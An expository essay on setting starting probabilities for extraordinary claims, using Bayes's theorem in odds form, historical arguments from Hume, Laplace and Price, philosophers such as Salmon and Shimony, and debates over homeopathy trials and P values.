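# Setting a starting probability for an extraordinary claim: the claimant's credentials and the claim's own plausibility

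## The question and the arithmetic it needs

People often have to judge a scientific claim before they have studied the evidence for it. An editor has to decide whether to send a paper to referees, and a physicist with a full inbox has to decide which messages to open. This is hardest with an *extraordinary claim*, meaning one that, if true, would require well-tested science to be wrong. At that stage, a reasoner can consider the content of the claim and the claimant's *credentials*, meaning reputation, post, publication record, field of training, and whatever else the reasoner knows about the claimant apart from the present claim. The *starting probability* is the probability the reasoner gives the claim on this basis, before examining the evidence.

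Suppose a hobbyist whom nobody has heard of announces a device that yields more energy than it takes in. If it works, the conservation of energy fails, and physicists have been testing that principle since the nineteenth century. Now suppose an identical announcement comes from a physicist with two hundred published papers. Should the two claims get different starting probabilities, and if so, how different? The physicist's claim should probably start higher, because someone of that standing is less likely to risk such an announcement without good reason. But its probability should probably still be below one half, because the physics against it is so well tested. Some arithmetic is needed to show why.

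### Odds and likelihood ratios

Because the device either works or doesn't, a probability of one in a million describes how strongly a person should believe that it works, given what that person knows, rather than the device itself. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), held that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. For example, if one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two only white, a ball from the third urn has a one-in-three chance of being black for someone who knows nothing else. If that person learns that the first urn holds white balls, the chance rises to one in two.

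The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of one in a thousand is odds of 1 to 999. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence, then takes a very short form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence,

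$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The derivation starts from two expressions for the probability that $H$ and $E$ both hold, $P(H\mid E)\,P(E)$ and $P(E\mid H)\,P(H)$. Setting them equal gives one equation, and the same step for $\neg H$ gives a second. Dividing the first by the second cancels $P(E)$.

Suppose the old odds are 1 to 999, and the evidence is 100 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 100 to 999, a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9%. That is about ninety times the old probability, but the claim is still very likely false. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 999, and reaching 99% would take a ratio of nearly 99,000. A second piece of evidence of the same strength, if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, would bring the odds to 10,000 to 999, a probability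 of about 91%.

A high likelihood ratio depends mostly on its denominator, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. No probability exceeds 1, so evidence that turns up 1% of the time when the claim is false cannot have a ratio above 100, however strongly the claim predicts it. Suppose the hobbyist's power meter shows more energy coming out than going in. A working device would almost certainly produce that reading, but so would a badly calibrated meter or a mistake about the phase of an alternating current. If one in ten non-working devices gives its inventor such a reading, the ratio is at most 10.

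### Before and after the name

The hobbyist and the physicist are making the same claim, and the claim has a probability of its own before either of them enters the picture. That is its *intrinsic plausibility*: the probability of the claim on background knowledge alone, ignoring who makes it. The starting probability comes from applying Bayes's theorem once, with the bare fact of the announcement as the evidence:

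$$\text{starting odds} = \text{intrinsic odds} \times \frac{P(\text{this person makes this claim}\mid \text{true})}{P(\text{this person makes this claim}\mid \text{false})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the intrinsic odds of the device are 1 to 1,000,000, and the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 2 when it comes from the hobbyist and 50 when it comes from the physicist. The starting odds are then 1 to 500,000 for the hobbyist and 1 to 20,000 for the physicist. The physicist's odds are 25 times better, but neither machine is likely to work. If the same two people instead made a claim with even intrinsic odds, such as a modest improvement to a battery, the same ratios would give probabilities of 67% and 98%. In that case, a reader could easily believe or doubt the claim because of who made it. The example assumes that the physicist's ratio is the same for batteries and free energy,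 but whether it would be is a separate question.

Keeping intrinsic plausibility separate from starting probability helps prevent counting the claimant's credentials twice. Double counting happens when someone raises the intrinsic odds because a serious physicist believes the claim, then multiplies those odds by 50 for the same reason.

Laplace noticed that when a man of impressive position and character reports something extraordinary with full conviction, hearers who lack information will find it just as probable as an ordinary statement from him. Better-informed hearers will reject it if it conflicts with well-established facts or the laws of nature. The uninformed hearers aren't exactly being foolish. They know nothing about the subject, so they can't judge the claim's intrinsic plausibility and rely entirely on the speaker's credentials.

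Intrinsic plausibility therefore varies from person to person. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, an essay on the probabilistic reading of that phrase, gives the example of a healing miracle attributed to the Virgin Mary, which is very extraordinary to someone who believes only in nature but much less so, or not at all, to a Catholic. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, don't want plausibility to depend on the person. They imagine a ufologist whose private odds on alien visitors have risen with every reported sighting, until they consider any unexplained light in the sky more likely alien than not. Pigliucci and Boudry propose basing the old odds on common background knowledge, which in practice means what the relevant scientific experts agree on. Someone still has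 to choose a number, but for the energy device there is plenty of expert agreement to base it on.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

Most people know this reasoning as a slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, but the idea is much older. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traces it to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof", and finds Arthur Ashley Sykes asking for "extraordinary evidence" in 1740. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi used a version with "proof" in place of "evidence" in 1975, two years before the earliest use by Sagan that O'Toole lists. Truzzi described the phrase as a reworking of Hume and Laplace, in an account reproduced in a mailing-list post called *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*.

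David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), starts from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argues that we trust witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something that experience has also taught us hardly ever happens, the two kinds of experience conflict, and the testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is. His maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony's falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports. Hume also recalls a Roman proverb, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". Cato was the Roman byword for integrity, so the proverb means that some claims are too improbable to believe even from the most trustworthy witness.

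Laplace added a reason close to the modern one. He argued that extraordinary events need "strong proofs" because the people who attest to them may be lying or mistaken, and the less probable the event is, the more probable it becomes that error or fraud explains the report.

An extraordinary claim is one with low old odds, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. The claim becomes more likely than not only if the ratio exceeds the odds against it, which takes evidence that would very rarely turn up if the claim were false. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) calls Sagan's maxim "essentially a paraphrasing of Bayes's Theorem". The particle physicist Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, also sees sense in the maxim. In an example close to the energy device, he says that anyone claiming to have seen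 a violation of energy conservation in proton collisions would need extremely strong evidence, because physicists' prior belief in such a violation is very low.

Weinberg (2024), in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, shows the effect with counts. An employee named Homer is often late. Traffic is the cause 98% of the time and alien abduction the other 2%, and Homer reports the true cause 95% of the time. Over 1,000 late arrivals, Homer blames traffic 932 times and is right 931 times. He blames aliens 68 times and is right 19 times, or 28%. Homer is equally accurate about both causes, but traffic delays are so common that a 5% error rate on them yields 49 false reports of abduction, against 19 true ones. The odds form gives the same answer in one step, since 1 to 49 times 95/5 is 19 to 49. A 2% rate is also very high for alien abductions. If they caused one late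 arrival in a million, Homer's report of one would raise its probability only to roughly 1 in 50,000.

Evidence that would be rare if a claim were false doesn't necessarily support the claim, because the same evidence may be even rarer if the claim is true. Lyons gives an example. In a short run of an experiment, background processes alone should produce 1 event, and background plus a new effect should produce 10. The experimenters see 10, and the likelihood ratio favors the new effect by about a million to one. In a run ten times as long, the predictions are 10 and 100, and the experimenters see 31. Both results are about equally surprising on background alone, and physicists would call each a little over "5 sigma". That is their usual threshold for announcing a discovery, and it means that background alone would produce a count at least that high no more than about 3 times in 10 million.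 But 31 is so far below 100 that the likelihood ratio in the longer run favors background alone by about a hundred million to one.

### Deming's objection

Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and argues that this has let people apply the word to anything that goes against majority opinion. One of Deming's examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact set off a sharp cooling about 12,900 years ago. Its proponents cited iridium and glass spherules in sediments of the right age, which Deming considers significant evidence, but two critics still dismissed the hypothesis as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Deming concludes that science has only one type of evidence, and that misuse of the slogan suppresses innovation and protects orthodoxy.

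Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) take up the complaint in *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence*, quoting Deming to support their view that the slogan has become a way to deny public funding to the search for alien technology. Some people do read the slogan as a defense of consensus. Hal Finney, a software developer quoted in David Thorstad's essay *Epistemics* (2023), took it to mean that we need a high degree of justification to depart from the majority view.

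Deming is right about the misuse. The odds form has no term for majority opinion, and novelty alone doesn't lower the odds. According to Weinberg, a claim that is new, useful or complicated doesn't need stronger evidence than usual unless it is also implausible. Expert agreement matters as a guide to what the background knowledge supports, which is how Pigliucci and Boudry use it, but experts can be wrong about that.

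The charge about two types of evidence is weaker, because the probabilistic reading needs only one type, which varies in strength. Lyons proposes a single scale for particle physics. The suggested thresholds run from 3 sigma for producing single top quarks, which the standard theory predicts, through 5 for the Higgs boson and 7 for pentaquarks, to more than 8 for neutrinos that travel faster than light. These thresholds also allow for how many places the experimenters looked and how much instrument errors might affect the results, so they aren't a pure measure of implausibility.

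Deming offers a replacement, drawn from Hume, in which extraordinary evidence means an extraordinarily large number of observations. A claim needs such evidence only when a very large number of observations contradict it, and those observations must come from trials identical in every respect. So cold fusion isn't extraordinary merely because nobody has achieved it. If an experimenter changes a single parameter and gets heat, Deming scores the evidence as "one-to-zero in favor of heat generation".

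This seems much too lenient. Nobody has ever tested the hobbyist's exact arrangement of magnets, so under this rule the energy device isn't extraordinary, and neither is a new version with the magnets rearranged. But a general law such as the conservation of energy carries over from the machines people have tested to the ones they haven't. The rule also doesn't fit Hume very well. Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and holds that the prince "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony, even though frost was only unlike anything in the prince's experience, not contrary to it.

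The prince was also wrong, since water does freeze. Someone who sets low odds on strange claims will sometimes set low odds on a true one. Evidence can raise those odds unless they are zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Pigliucci and Boudry accordingly allow automatic rejection only for claims with a probability of exactly zero, such as logically incoherent ones. They consider alien visits to Earth exceedingly improbable, but think a televised visit by aliens to the United Nations would force a skeptic to accept them. Eldadi and colleagues argue that with some $10^{22}$ habitable planets in the observable universe, the extraordinary claim is that Earth has the only technological civilization. This is an argument for raising the prior odds, which the odds form allows, but it doesn't show that any particular object is alien technology. *Strategies and Advice for the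 Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* warns against confusing the two, since one can think a prior is too low without thinking that the probability after the evidence is near one.

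## How implausible the claim is in itself

A machine that creates energy and a new use for an old drug would both be surprising if real, but the machine would be far more surprising, and a journal editor could see this without knowing who wrote the two papers. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990) that scientists make such judgments all the time. In Bayes's theorem, these judgments belong in the *prior probability*, or prior, which is the probability of a claim before the new evidence comes in.

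One of Salmon's examples is gravity. If gravity spreads out evenly in all directions from a particle of matter, then at twice the distance it covers a sphere with four times the surface area, so it should be a quarter as strong. This argument is older than Newton, and it made the inverse-square law plausible without any measurement of the force.

### Salmon's criteria

In 1967 Salmon sorted the grounds for such judgments into formal, material and pragmatic criteria.

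The formal criteria concern whether a claim is logically consistent with itself and with laws that scientists already accept. Salmon's example is Immanuel Velikovsky's book *Worlds in Collision* (1950), which explained some biblical miracles as real astronomical events. In one of them, the Earth briefly stops rotating, so the Sun seems to stand still. But angular momentum is conserved, so a spinning body keeps spinning unless an outside force twists it. Stopping the Earth and starting it again would each take an enormous twist. Salmon calls Velikovsky's explanations "utterly implausible" for this reason.

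The material criteria concern what the claim says. Simplicity is the best known, but how much of it to expect depends on the field. Physicists may find it less plausible that quarks are fundamental as the number of types grows. But according to Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, archaeologists would reject drought alone as an oversimplified explanation of why people abandoned a large dwelling at Grasshopper, Arizona, in the fourteenth century.

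Symmetry is another material criterion. Light behaves both as a wave and as particles, so Louis de Broglie proposed that particles of matter also have wavelengths, and experiments on electrons supported the idea. Salmon's example of analogy is a Canadian study in which rats that ate large doses of saccharin got bladder cancer more often. Rats and people are physiologically similar, so the result made it plausible that saccharin causes cancer in people too. Toxicologists later traced the tumors to a mechanism that doesn't carry over to humans, so the analogy gave a reasonable prior for a claim that turned out to be false.

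The pragmatic criteria concern where the claim came from, including who proposed it. Salmon gives the ideas of cranks a negligible chance of being right, and doubts that competent scientists lend much plausibility to ideas outside their own specialty. One example is L. Ron Hubbard, an engineer with no training in psychology who wrote *Dianetics*. These judgments may be sound, but they concern credentials, which are counted in the likelihood ratio of the announcement, so only the formal and material criteria belong in intrinsic plausibility.

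### Priors as success rates

We can use these criteria to sort claims into more and less plausible, but not to interpret a prior of one in a thousand. Salmon interprets priors as "our best estimates of the frequencies with which certain kinds of hypotheses succeed". On this view, someone who gives a claim one chance in a thousand expects about one in a thousand claims of that kind to turn out true.

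Salmon thinks a sensible person wants priors that match how often similar hypotheses succeed, just as someone betting on a coin wants odds that match how often it lands heads. Priors can then be right or wrong. The rules of probability alone require only that a scientist's probabilities be consistent with one another, so they would let a scientist give a hypothesis a tiny prior because of a hangover or because its author has the wrong politics.

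It is hard to say what counts as the same kind. Salmon's teacher, Hans Reichenbach, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Salmon preferred the broadest class that is still homogeneous, meaning that no relevant feature divides it further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*. For the hobbyist's energy device, all new inventions would be too broad a class, since it includes better batteries, and machines with exactly this arrangement of magnets would be too narrow, since there are no earlier ones. Machines that supposedly put out more energy than they take in seem about right, because they share the feature that makes the claim implausible.

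For most claims, nobody has the counts. Salmon admits that the estimates are rough, that a range may be better than a single number, and that scientists rely on more experience than they could write down. It is also unclear what should count as success, since many good theories have later needed correction. Iranzo (2009), in *Probabilidad inicial y éxito probabilístico*, keeps Salmon's link between priors and the history of science but proposes to measure past success in terms of probability.

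Salmon points out that enough evidence will bring two people with very different priors to agreement only if they agree on how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis. Iranzo adds that the mathematical proofs of convergence assume ideal conditions that are rare in real science. The common defense of rough priors, that they soon stop mattering as evidence comes in, also doesn't help with setting a starting probability, which by definition comes before the evidence.

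Experience can also mislead people. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, and from then on anyone with a battery, a wire and a compass could have discovered that an electric current moves the needle. Hans Christian Oersted did so in 1820. Physicists knew that a static charge doesn't affect a compass, which suggested by analogy that a current wouldn't either. The needle also turns crosswise to the wire, which nobody expected. Salmon attributes some of the delay to metaphysical commitments inherited from Descartes. For twenty years, physicists seem to have given a low prior to something true and easy to check, although no well-tested law contradicted it.

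### Serious proposals and unknown theories

Mistakes like this are a reason not to set priors too low. In *Vindication*, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony states that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of an investigation. He calls this rule the tempering condition and credits it to Harold Jeffreys. His general approach, *tempered personalism*, treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief but limits them with rules like this one.

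The condition allows a lower prior when stronger evidence could be obtained. Suppose three good experiments could each give a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and share no weaknesses. Together they would multiply the odds by a billion. A claim that started at 1 to 1,000,000 would end at 1,000 to 1 in its favor, so the condition allows that prior. A claim that started at 1 to $10^{30}$ would still be at 1 to $10^{21}$, so the experiments could never have made it probable. The condition therefore allows severe skepticism, as long as some feasible set of results could overturn it.

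The weak point is the phrase "seriously proposed". The philosopher Paul Teller objected that Shimony had not fully explained it. Shimony replied that one could read it narrowly, to cover only people with credentials from successful scientific institutions, or broadly, to cover anyone who works to those institutions' standards. He prefers the broad reading. It is also better for judging intrinsic plausibility, because the narrow reading would make that judgment depend on credentials. On the broad reading, a hobbyist's proposal is serious if the hobbyist measures input and output carefully and looks for errors, but a drawing alone is not enough.

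Shimony also thinks that current theories should usually get fairly low priors, because science is hard and the right theory is often one that nobody has thought of yet. A large share of the probability should go to a *catch-all hypothesis*, which says that none of the current candidates is correct. Salmon illustrates this with astronomy around 1600. Someone who divided all the probability between Ptolemy's system, with the planets circling the Earth, and Copernicus's, with the Earth circling the Sun, would have had none left for Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Salmon considers Tycho's system the best theory available until Newton, because it fitted both the phases of Venus and the lack of any visible shift in the stars over the year.

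For the energy device, the catch-all weakens the inventor's case more than it strengthens it. If the meter reading is real and nobody can explain it, the cause may be an energy source or an error that nobody has thought of, and either would leave the conservation of energy intact. The catch-all also includes unknown physics, but alongside many more ordinary explanations.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

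*Extraordinary claims*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, gives a shorter list than Salmon's. On its account, a claim is extraordinary if it has complexity or precise detail that nothing yet supports, or if it violates deep generalizations about how the world works.

Adding detail to a claim makes it less probable, because every part has to be true for the whole to be true. If a claim includes ten independent details, and each has an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024. An inventor who says only that a device works is therefore more likely to be right than one who also says that it works by a particular kind of vibration, at one frequency, and only with copper wire. Listeners may still find the more detailed story more convincing.

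Arbital explains depth with the example of someone who knows the physics of carbon dioxide but has never seen a temperature record. That person hears that adding a lot of the gas to the atmosphere will warm the planet. The claim conflicts with the generalization that summers in the imaginary country Fredonia have never averaged above 30°C, but it follows from the generalization that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light. The generalization about the gas should take priority because it holds very precisely for every molecule anyone has tested, while summer temperatures vary a good deal. It is also nearer the start of the causal chain, since the gas affects Fredonia's weather but the weather can't change how the gas absorbs light. So the warming claim is ordinary, even though it predicts something that has never happened before.

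On this account, a claim isn't made extraordinary by the importance of its consequences, the burden of acting on it, or how few people believe it. A motive to lie doesn't make it extraordinary either. In Arbital's example, a stranger claims to own an apartment in New York and offers to rent it out. The stranger may be running a scam, so their word is weak evidence and a sensible tenant would check. But the claim itself is ordinary, because plenty of people own apartments in New York. In the odds form, the motive lowers the likelihood ratio but doesn't change the intrinsic odds.

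The economist Robin Hanson thinks people often misjudge how implausible a claim is, and explains why in *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Just as a warehouse owner puts the strongest locks on the most valuable goods, Hanson suggests, groups that depend on a belief for their funding may want the strongest priors against the claims that would cost them most. He calls these *change-blocking priors* because their function is to prevent change. The size of a claim's consequences is very weak evidence of whether it is true. Claims with large consequences and only modestly low priors are some of the most promising to study.

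Hanson lists claims that once met this kind of resistance, including meteorites, continental drift and bacteria as a cause of ulcers. He lists only claims that turned out to be right, so the list can't be used to estimate how often resisted claims succeed. But it does fit the distinction between deep and shallow generalizations. Accepting meteorites meant giving up a belief about what falls from the sky, and accepting the bacteria meant giving up a belief about the stomach. Neither change required a basic law of physics to be false. Hanson makes an exception for claims that undermine well-established deep theories. Those claims do deserve low priors, and the claim about the energy device is one of them.

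### Four claims, from least to most plausible

A practical way to use all this is to ask what would have to be false if the claim were true.

A perpetual-motion machine that puts out more energy than it takes in would violate the conservation of energy. This is one of the deepest generalizations in science, since it covers every machine, chemical reaction and living thing that anyone has measured. The mathematician Emmy Noether gave it a theoretical basis in 1918, when she proved that in theories of the kind physicists use, energy is conserved as long as the laws don't change over time. A working machine would therefore mean that the laws change, or that physicists have the wrong kind of theory. The change would have to be large enough to drive a machine on a workbench, yet have gone undetected through two centuries of precise measurement.

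Homeopathy at extreme dilution comes next. A common strength is "30C", which means that the maker dilutes a substance to one part in a hundred, thirty times over. Suppose that the first solution contains $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules of the substance, which is one mole, and that the maker prepares the same volume at each step. After $n$ steps the expected number of molecules left is

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{23}}{100^{\,n}}$$

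After 12 steps, the expected number of molecules of the original substance is 0.6, so there may well be none left. After 30 steps it is about $6 \times 10^{-37}$, so the product is water.

If the product nevertheless has a specific effect on patients, then a drug can act without molecules. Water would have to keep a record of what it once contained, one that differed between remedies and excluded all the other substances the water had touched. The record would often have to survive drying on a sugar pill, and the body would then have to respond to it. The claim therefore has both of Arbital's marks, because it conflicts with basic chemistry and adds many unsupported details. Steven Novella, a neurologist, adds in The NESS's *Why Prior Probability Matters* (2019) that researchers have found no mechanism in 200 years of study. Whether this is more plausible than perpetual motion is debatable.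 The case for ranking it slightly higher is that the physics of liquid water has no single exact law, comparable to the conservation of energy, that the claim would break.

A room-temperature superconductor is much more plausible than either. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, and the established ones need strong cooling, enormous pressure or both. One that worked at room temperature and normal pressure would not require any basic law to be false. It would break a pattern in the materials people have tried so far, which is more like the record of summers in Fredonia. The discovery could transform power grids and medical scanners, which may be why it sounds extraordinary. Hanson lists it among the claims that skeptics resist because of their implications. But the claim that some such material exists is much more likely to be true than the claim that this gray powder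 is one, because nearly all materials lack this property and earlier announcements of this kind also count against the powder.

An unexpected drug effect needs the least evidence. Drugs act on many parts of the body, and nobody knows everything that any of them does, so a new effect usually means only that our knowledge was incomplete. Ernst (2026) recalls in *Testing the implausible* that doctors knew aspirin reduces fever and prevents blood clots before anyone fully understood how. That doesn't make any given effect likely, because most new ideas in science turn out to be wrong, including ones that break no laws of nature, as Novella notes. But a few good trials can establish a drug effect, while they could not establish that the energy device works.

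### The dispute in medicine

Doctors have argued about intrinsic plausibility more than most scientists have, because they run so many trials of treatments that physicists and chemists consider impossible. *Evidence-based medicine*, the movement to base treatment on systematic research, gives the most weight to clinical trials. Edzard Ernst, a physician who has spent decades studying alternative medicine, complains in *Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence* (2026) that its proponents ask whether a treatment worked in a study without first asking whether it could reasonably work.

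The danger is the same as with Homer's reports of alien abduction. In Novella's medical example, a 95% accurate test is used to detect a disease that 1% of the population has, and only 16% of those who test positive are ill. A trial is a similar test, with treatments in place of patients. Novella remembers a conference at which a believer in extrasensory perception argued that the research showed as large an effect as the research on aspirin and strokes, so anyone who accepted one should accept the other. But extrasensory perception has a lower prior probability, so accepting one doesn't require accepting the other, even if the effects are equal.

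Trials usually report a *P value*, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the treatment does nothing. Many doctors think that a P value of 0.05 means a 95% chance that the treatment works, which is a mistake. Kimball Atwood, a physician writing for Science-Based Medicine, recommends using the *Bayes factor* instead, following the statistician Steven Goodman. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for the data, so it keeps the strength of the evidence apart from the plausibility of the treatment. For a result that lies $z$ standard errors away from no effect, with errors that follow the usual bell curve, the ratio in favor of an effect can't exceed

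$$e^{z^2/2}$$

The ratio reaches this maximum only if the true effect is exactly the size observed. A P value of 0.04 corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.05, so the ratio is at most 8.2, which is much weaker evidence than most readers of medical journals would guess.

Atwood suggests trying a range of prior odds, from 8 to 1 against the treatment to 99,999 to 1 against, on a homeopathy trial with a P value of about 0.04. If the odds start at 8 to 1 against, the trial raises the probability that the treatment works to roughly one half. If they start at 99,999 to 1 against, it raises the probability to about 1 in 12,000. Atwood considers even starting odds of 99,999 to 1 against far too generous to homeopathy.

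One objection is that if the prior is so low that no trial could change anyone's mind, running the trial is pointless and refusing to run it looks like dogma. Atwood agrees that as the prior approaches zero, no amount of error-prone trial data should persuade anyone. Science-Based Medicine's *Homeopathy and plausibility* reports that Peter Fisher, a prominent homeopath, accused the critics of "negative plausibility bias". The article replies that homeopathy is extremely implausible and that the clinical evidence also shows it doesn't work. Science-Based Medicine's *Plausibility bias* argues that rejecting homeopathy on scientific grounds is not closed-minded.

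One version of Fisher's complaint would be fair. If a reviewer marks down a trial's quality only because its result is implausible, and then multiplies the weakened evidence by a low prior, the reviewer has counted the implausibility twice. Reviewers can avoid this by grading the trial's methods without looking at its result, and applying the prior afterwards.

Ernst gives arguments for and against testing implausible treatments. Research money is limited, and it is ethically doubtful to enroll patients in a trial of something that almost certainly does nothing. Small trials of alternative treatments sometimes give slightly positive results that later fail to replicate, so more of them may only confuse the public. But testing only plausible ideas would protect current theory from surprising results. For highly improbable treatments, Ernst proposes requiring good laboratory evidence, such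 as a reproducible physiological effect, before any trial in patients.

This seems right. A clinical trial is a poor test partly because the prior is low, but also because trials can go wrong in so many ways. If flaws in design or reporting produce a positive result in one out of twenty trials of useless treatments, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, however many patients take part. A laboratory test can achieve a much higher ratio. Suppose a homeopath has a method for telling a 30C remedy from plain water. Someone else fills twenty coded vials, tossing a coin each time to decide which liquid goes in. A person who is only guessing will get all twenty right about once in a million tries. Cheating or a leaked code would soon become the most likely explanation of a perfect score, so other laboratories would have to repeat the test with their own vials. But a few such successes could shift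 even very low odds, so the test gives the homeopath the chance that Shimony's condition requires, at a small fraction of the cost of a trial and with no risk to patients.

Ernst proposes that researchers should have to explain how a treatment might work before they can launch an expensive trial, and that a treatment fails if nobody can explain it without contradicting science. Aspirin is a weaker objection to this policy than it first appears, because the policy, read strictly, requires only a possible mechanism. Aspirin would have passed easily, since it is a chemical that reaches the blood in large amounts and many ordinary mechanisms could have explained its effects. A rule that required the correct mechanism in advance would have excluded aspirin and many other useful drugs.

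Deciding whether to test a claim takes more than a correct prior. *Plausibility and Experiment* (1993), a dissertation at Indiana University, argues that philosophers and sociologists of science have often confused how plausible an idea is with whether it is worth pursuing. An unlikely idea can be worth testing if the test is cheap and the idea would matter enough, while a likely idea may not be worth an expensive test. A claim's importance should therefore affect the decision to test it, but not its prior.

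## How much the claimant's word counts as evidence

When a physicist announces an energy device, the physicist's reputation could affect either the prior or the likelihood ratio. Salmon includes it in the prior with his other pragmatic criteria, while Arbital includes it in the likelihood ratio. According to Arbital, if prestigious scientists usually wouldn't believe a claim unless it were true, their belief is moderately strong evidence for it but shouldn't affect the prior.

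Both methods give the same answer if the reasoner counts the claimant only once. In an invented example, established researchers test 100,100 possible drug effects, of which 100 are real, and announce half of the real ones and 1% of the others. Arbital's method multiplies the intrinsic odds of 1 to 1,000 by the likelihood ratio of an announcement, which is 50% divided by 1%, or 50. This gives starting odds of 1 to 20. Salmon's method uses how often such announcements succeed. Here 50 are true and 1,000 are false, which is again 1 to 20. Multiplying Salmon's 1 to 20 by 50 because the researcher is well established would count the researcher twice and give a probability of 71% instead of 5%.

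It is more convenient to account for the claimant in the likelihood ratio, because we then have to consider what this person would have said if the claim were false. Credentials alone are no evidence about the device, since the physicist would have two hundred papers whether or not it worked. They matter because they affect how strong the announcement is as evidence. The denominator of the ratio is the *false-report rate*, the probability that this claimant would make this claim if it were false. It is easy to confuse with the share of all the claimant's statements that are false, and much of the historical argument about testimony depends on the difference.

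### Laplace's urns

Laplace imagined a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. Someone draws one number from an urn of a thousand, and the witness says it was number 79.

The witness could have come to report 79 in two ways. If 79 really came up and the witness told the truth, the probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. If some other number came up, the witness lied and picked 79 from the 999 numbers that had not come up. The probability of that is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1/10,000. The true report is nine times as probable as the false one, so the probability that 79 came up is 9/10, up from 1/1,000 before the witness spoke.

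Now the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports a white ball. The probability of a true report is still 9/10,000. But a witness who lies about seeing a black ball can only say it was white, so the probability of a false report is 999/1,000 × 1/10, or 999/10,000. The probability that the ball was white is therefore 9/1,008, a little under 1%.

| Report | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
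|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79, from 1,000 numbers | 1 in 9,990 | 8,991 | 90% |
| Number 79, from a witness with money on it | 1 in 90 | 81 | 7.5% |
| White ball, from 1,000 balls | 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.9% |
| White ball, from 1,000,000 balls | 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.0009% |

In the first three rows, the intrinsic odds are 1 to 999 and the witness lies equally often. The results differ because of how many false reports the witness could have made and how attractive this one was. A witness with a large stake on 79 has a reason to choose it when lying. Laplace supposes that the chance of choosing it then rises from 1/999 to 1/9, which lowers the probability that 79 won from 90% to 7.5%. The stake might also make the witness more likely to report 79 if it did win, but that can only raise the chance of a true report from 9/10 to 1, and the probability that 79 won would then be only 8.3%.

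A witness can be so unreliable that their report counts against a claim. If the urn holds only two numbers and the witness tells the truth four times in ten, a report that number 1 was drawn lowers the probability of that draw from 50% to 40%.

### Hume's maxim and Price's lottery

Hume's maxim weighs a miracle against the falsehood of the testimony for it. In the language of probability, an announcement $A$ makes a claim $H$ more likely than not exactly when

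$$P(H)\,P(A\mid H) > P(\neg H)\,P(A\mid \neg H)$$

The left side is the probability that the event happened and the witness reports it, and the right side is the probability that it didn't happen and the witness reports it anyway. Read this way, the maxim follows from Bayes's theorem, and some critics have complained that it only amounts to believing whatever is more probable. That seems a little unfair, because the maxim also specifies what to compare. But Hume also wrote as if we should weigh the general reliability of witnesses against the rarity of the event, which can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

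A report can deserve belief even when the event it describes was less probable than a mistake in the report. Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had published Bayes's theorem after Bayes died, showed this in 1767 with the example of a newspaper that prints the number of the winning lottery ticket. The odds against that ticket were many thousands to one, and newspapers make mistakes much more often than that. Yet we believe printed lottery results, and we are nearly always right.

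The newspaper's report is like Laplace's number 79. A misprint could have named any of the losing tickets, so the probability that it would name this one is tiny. According to *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016), the philosopher John Earman made the same point about a witness who says that John Doe won the lottery. We have to ask how likely the witness was to falsely name Doe in particular. Price's objection therefore defeats the crude version of Hume's argument. But it gives little support to reports of miracles, because someone who invents or imagines a miracle has far fewer stories to choose from than there are losing tickets, and strong reasons to prefer some of them.

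Scientific claims often combine both kinds. Suppose the hobbyist says that the device puts out 3.7% more energy than it takes in. The exact figure is like number 79. An error could easily have produced 2.9% or 5.1% instead, but a real effect could have been any of those sizes too, so the precision cancels out of the likelihood ratio. That leaves the claim that more energy came out than went in, which is like the white ball. The figure would count in the hobbyist's favor only if a theory had predicted 3.7% in advance and the hobbyist hadn't known what number to aim for.

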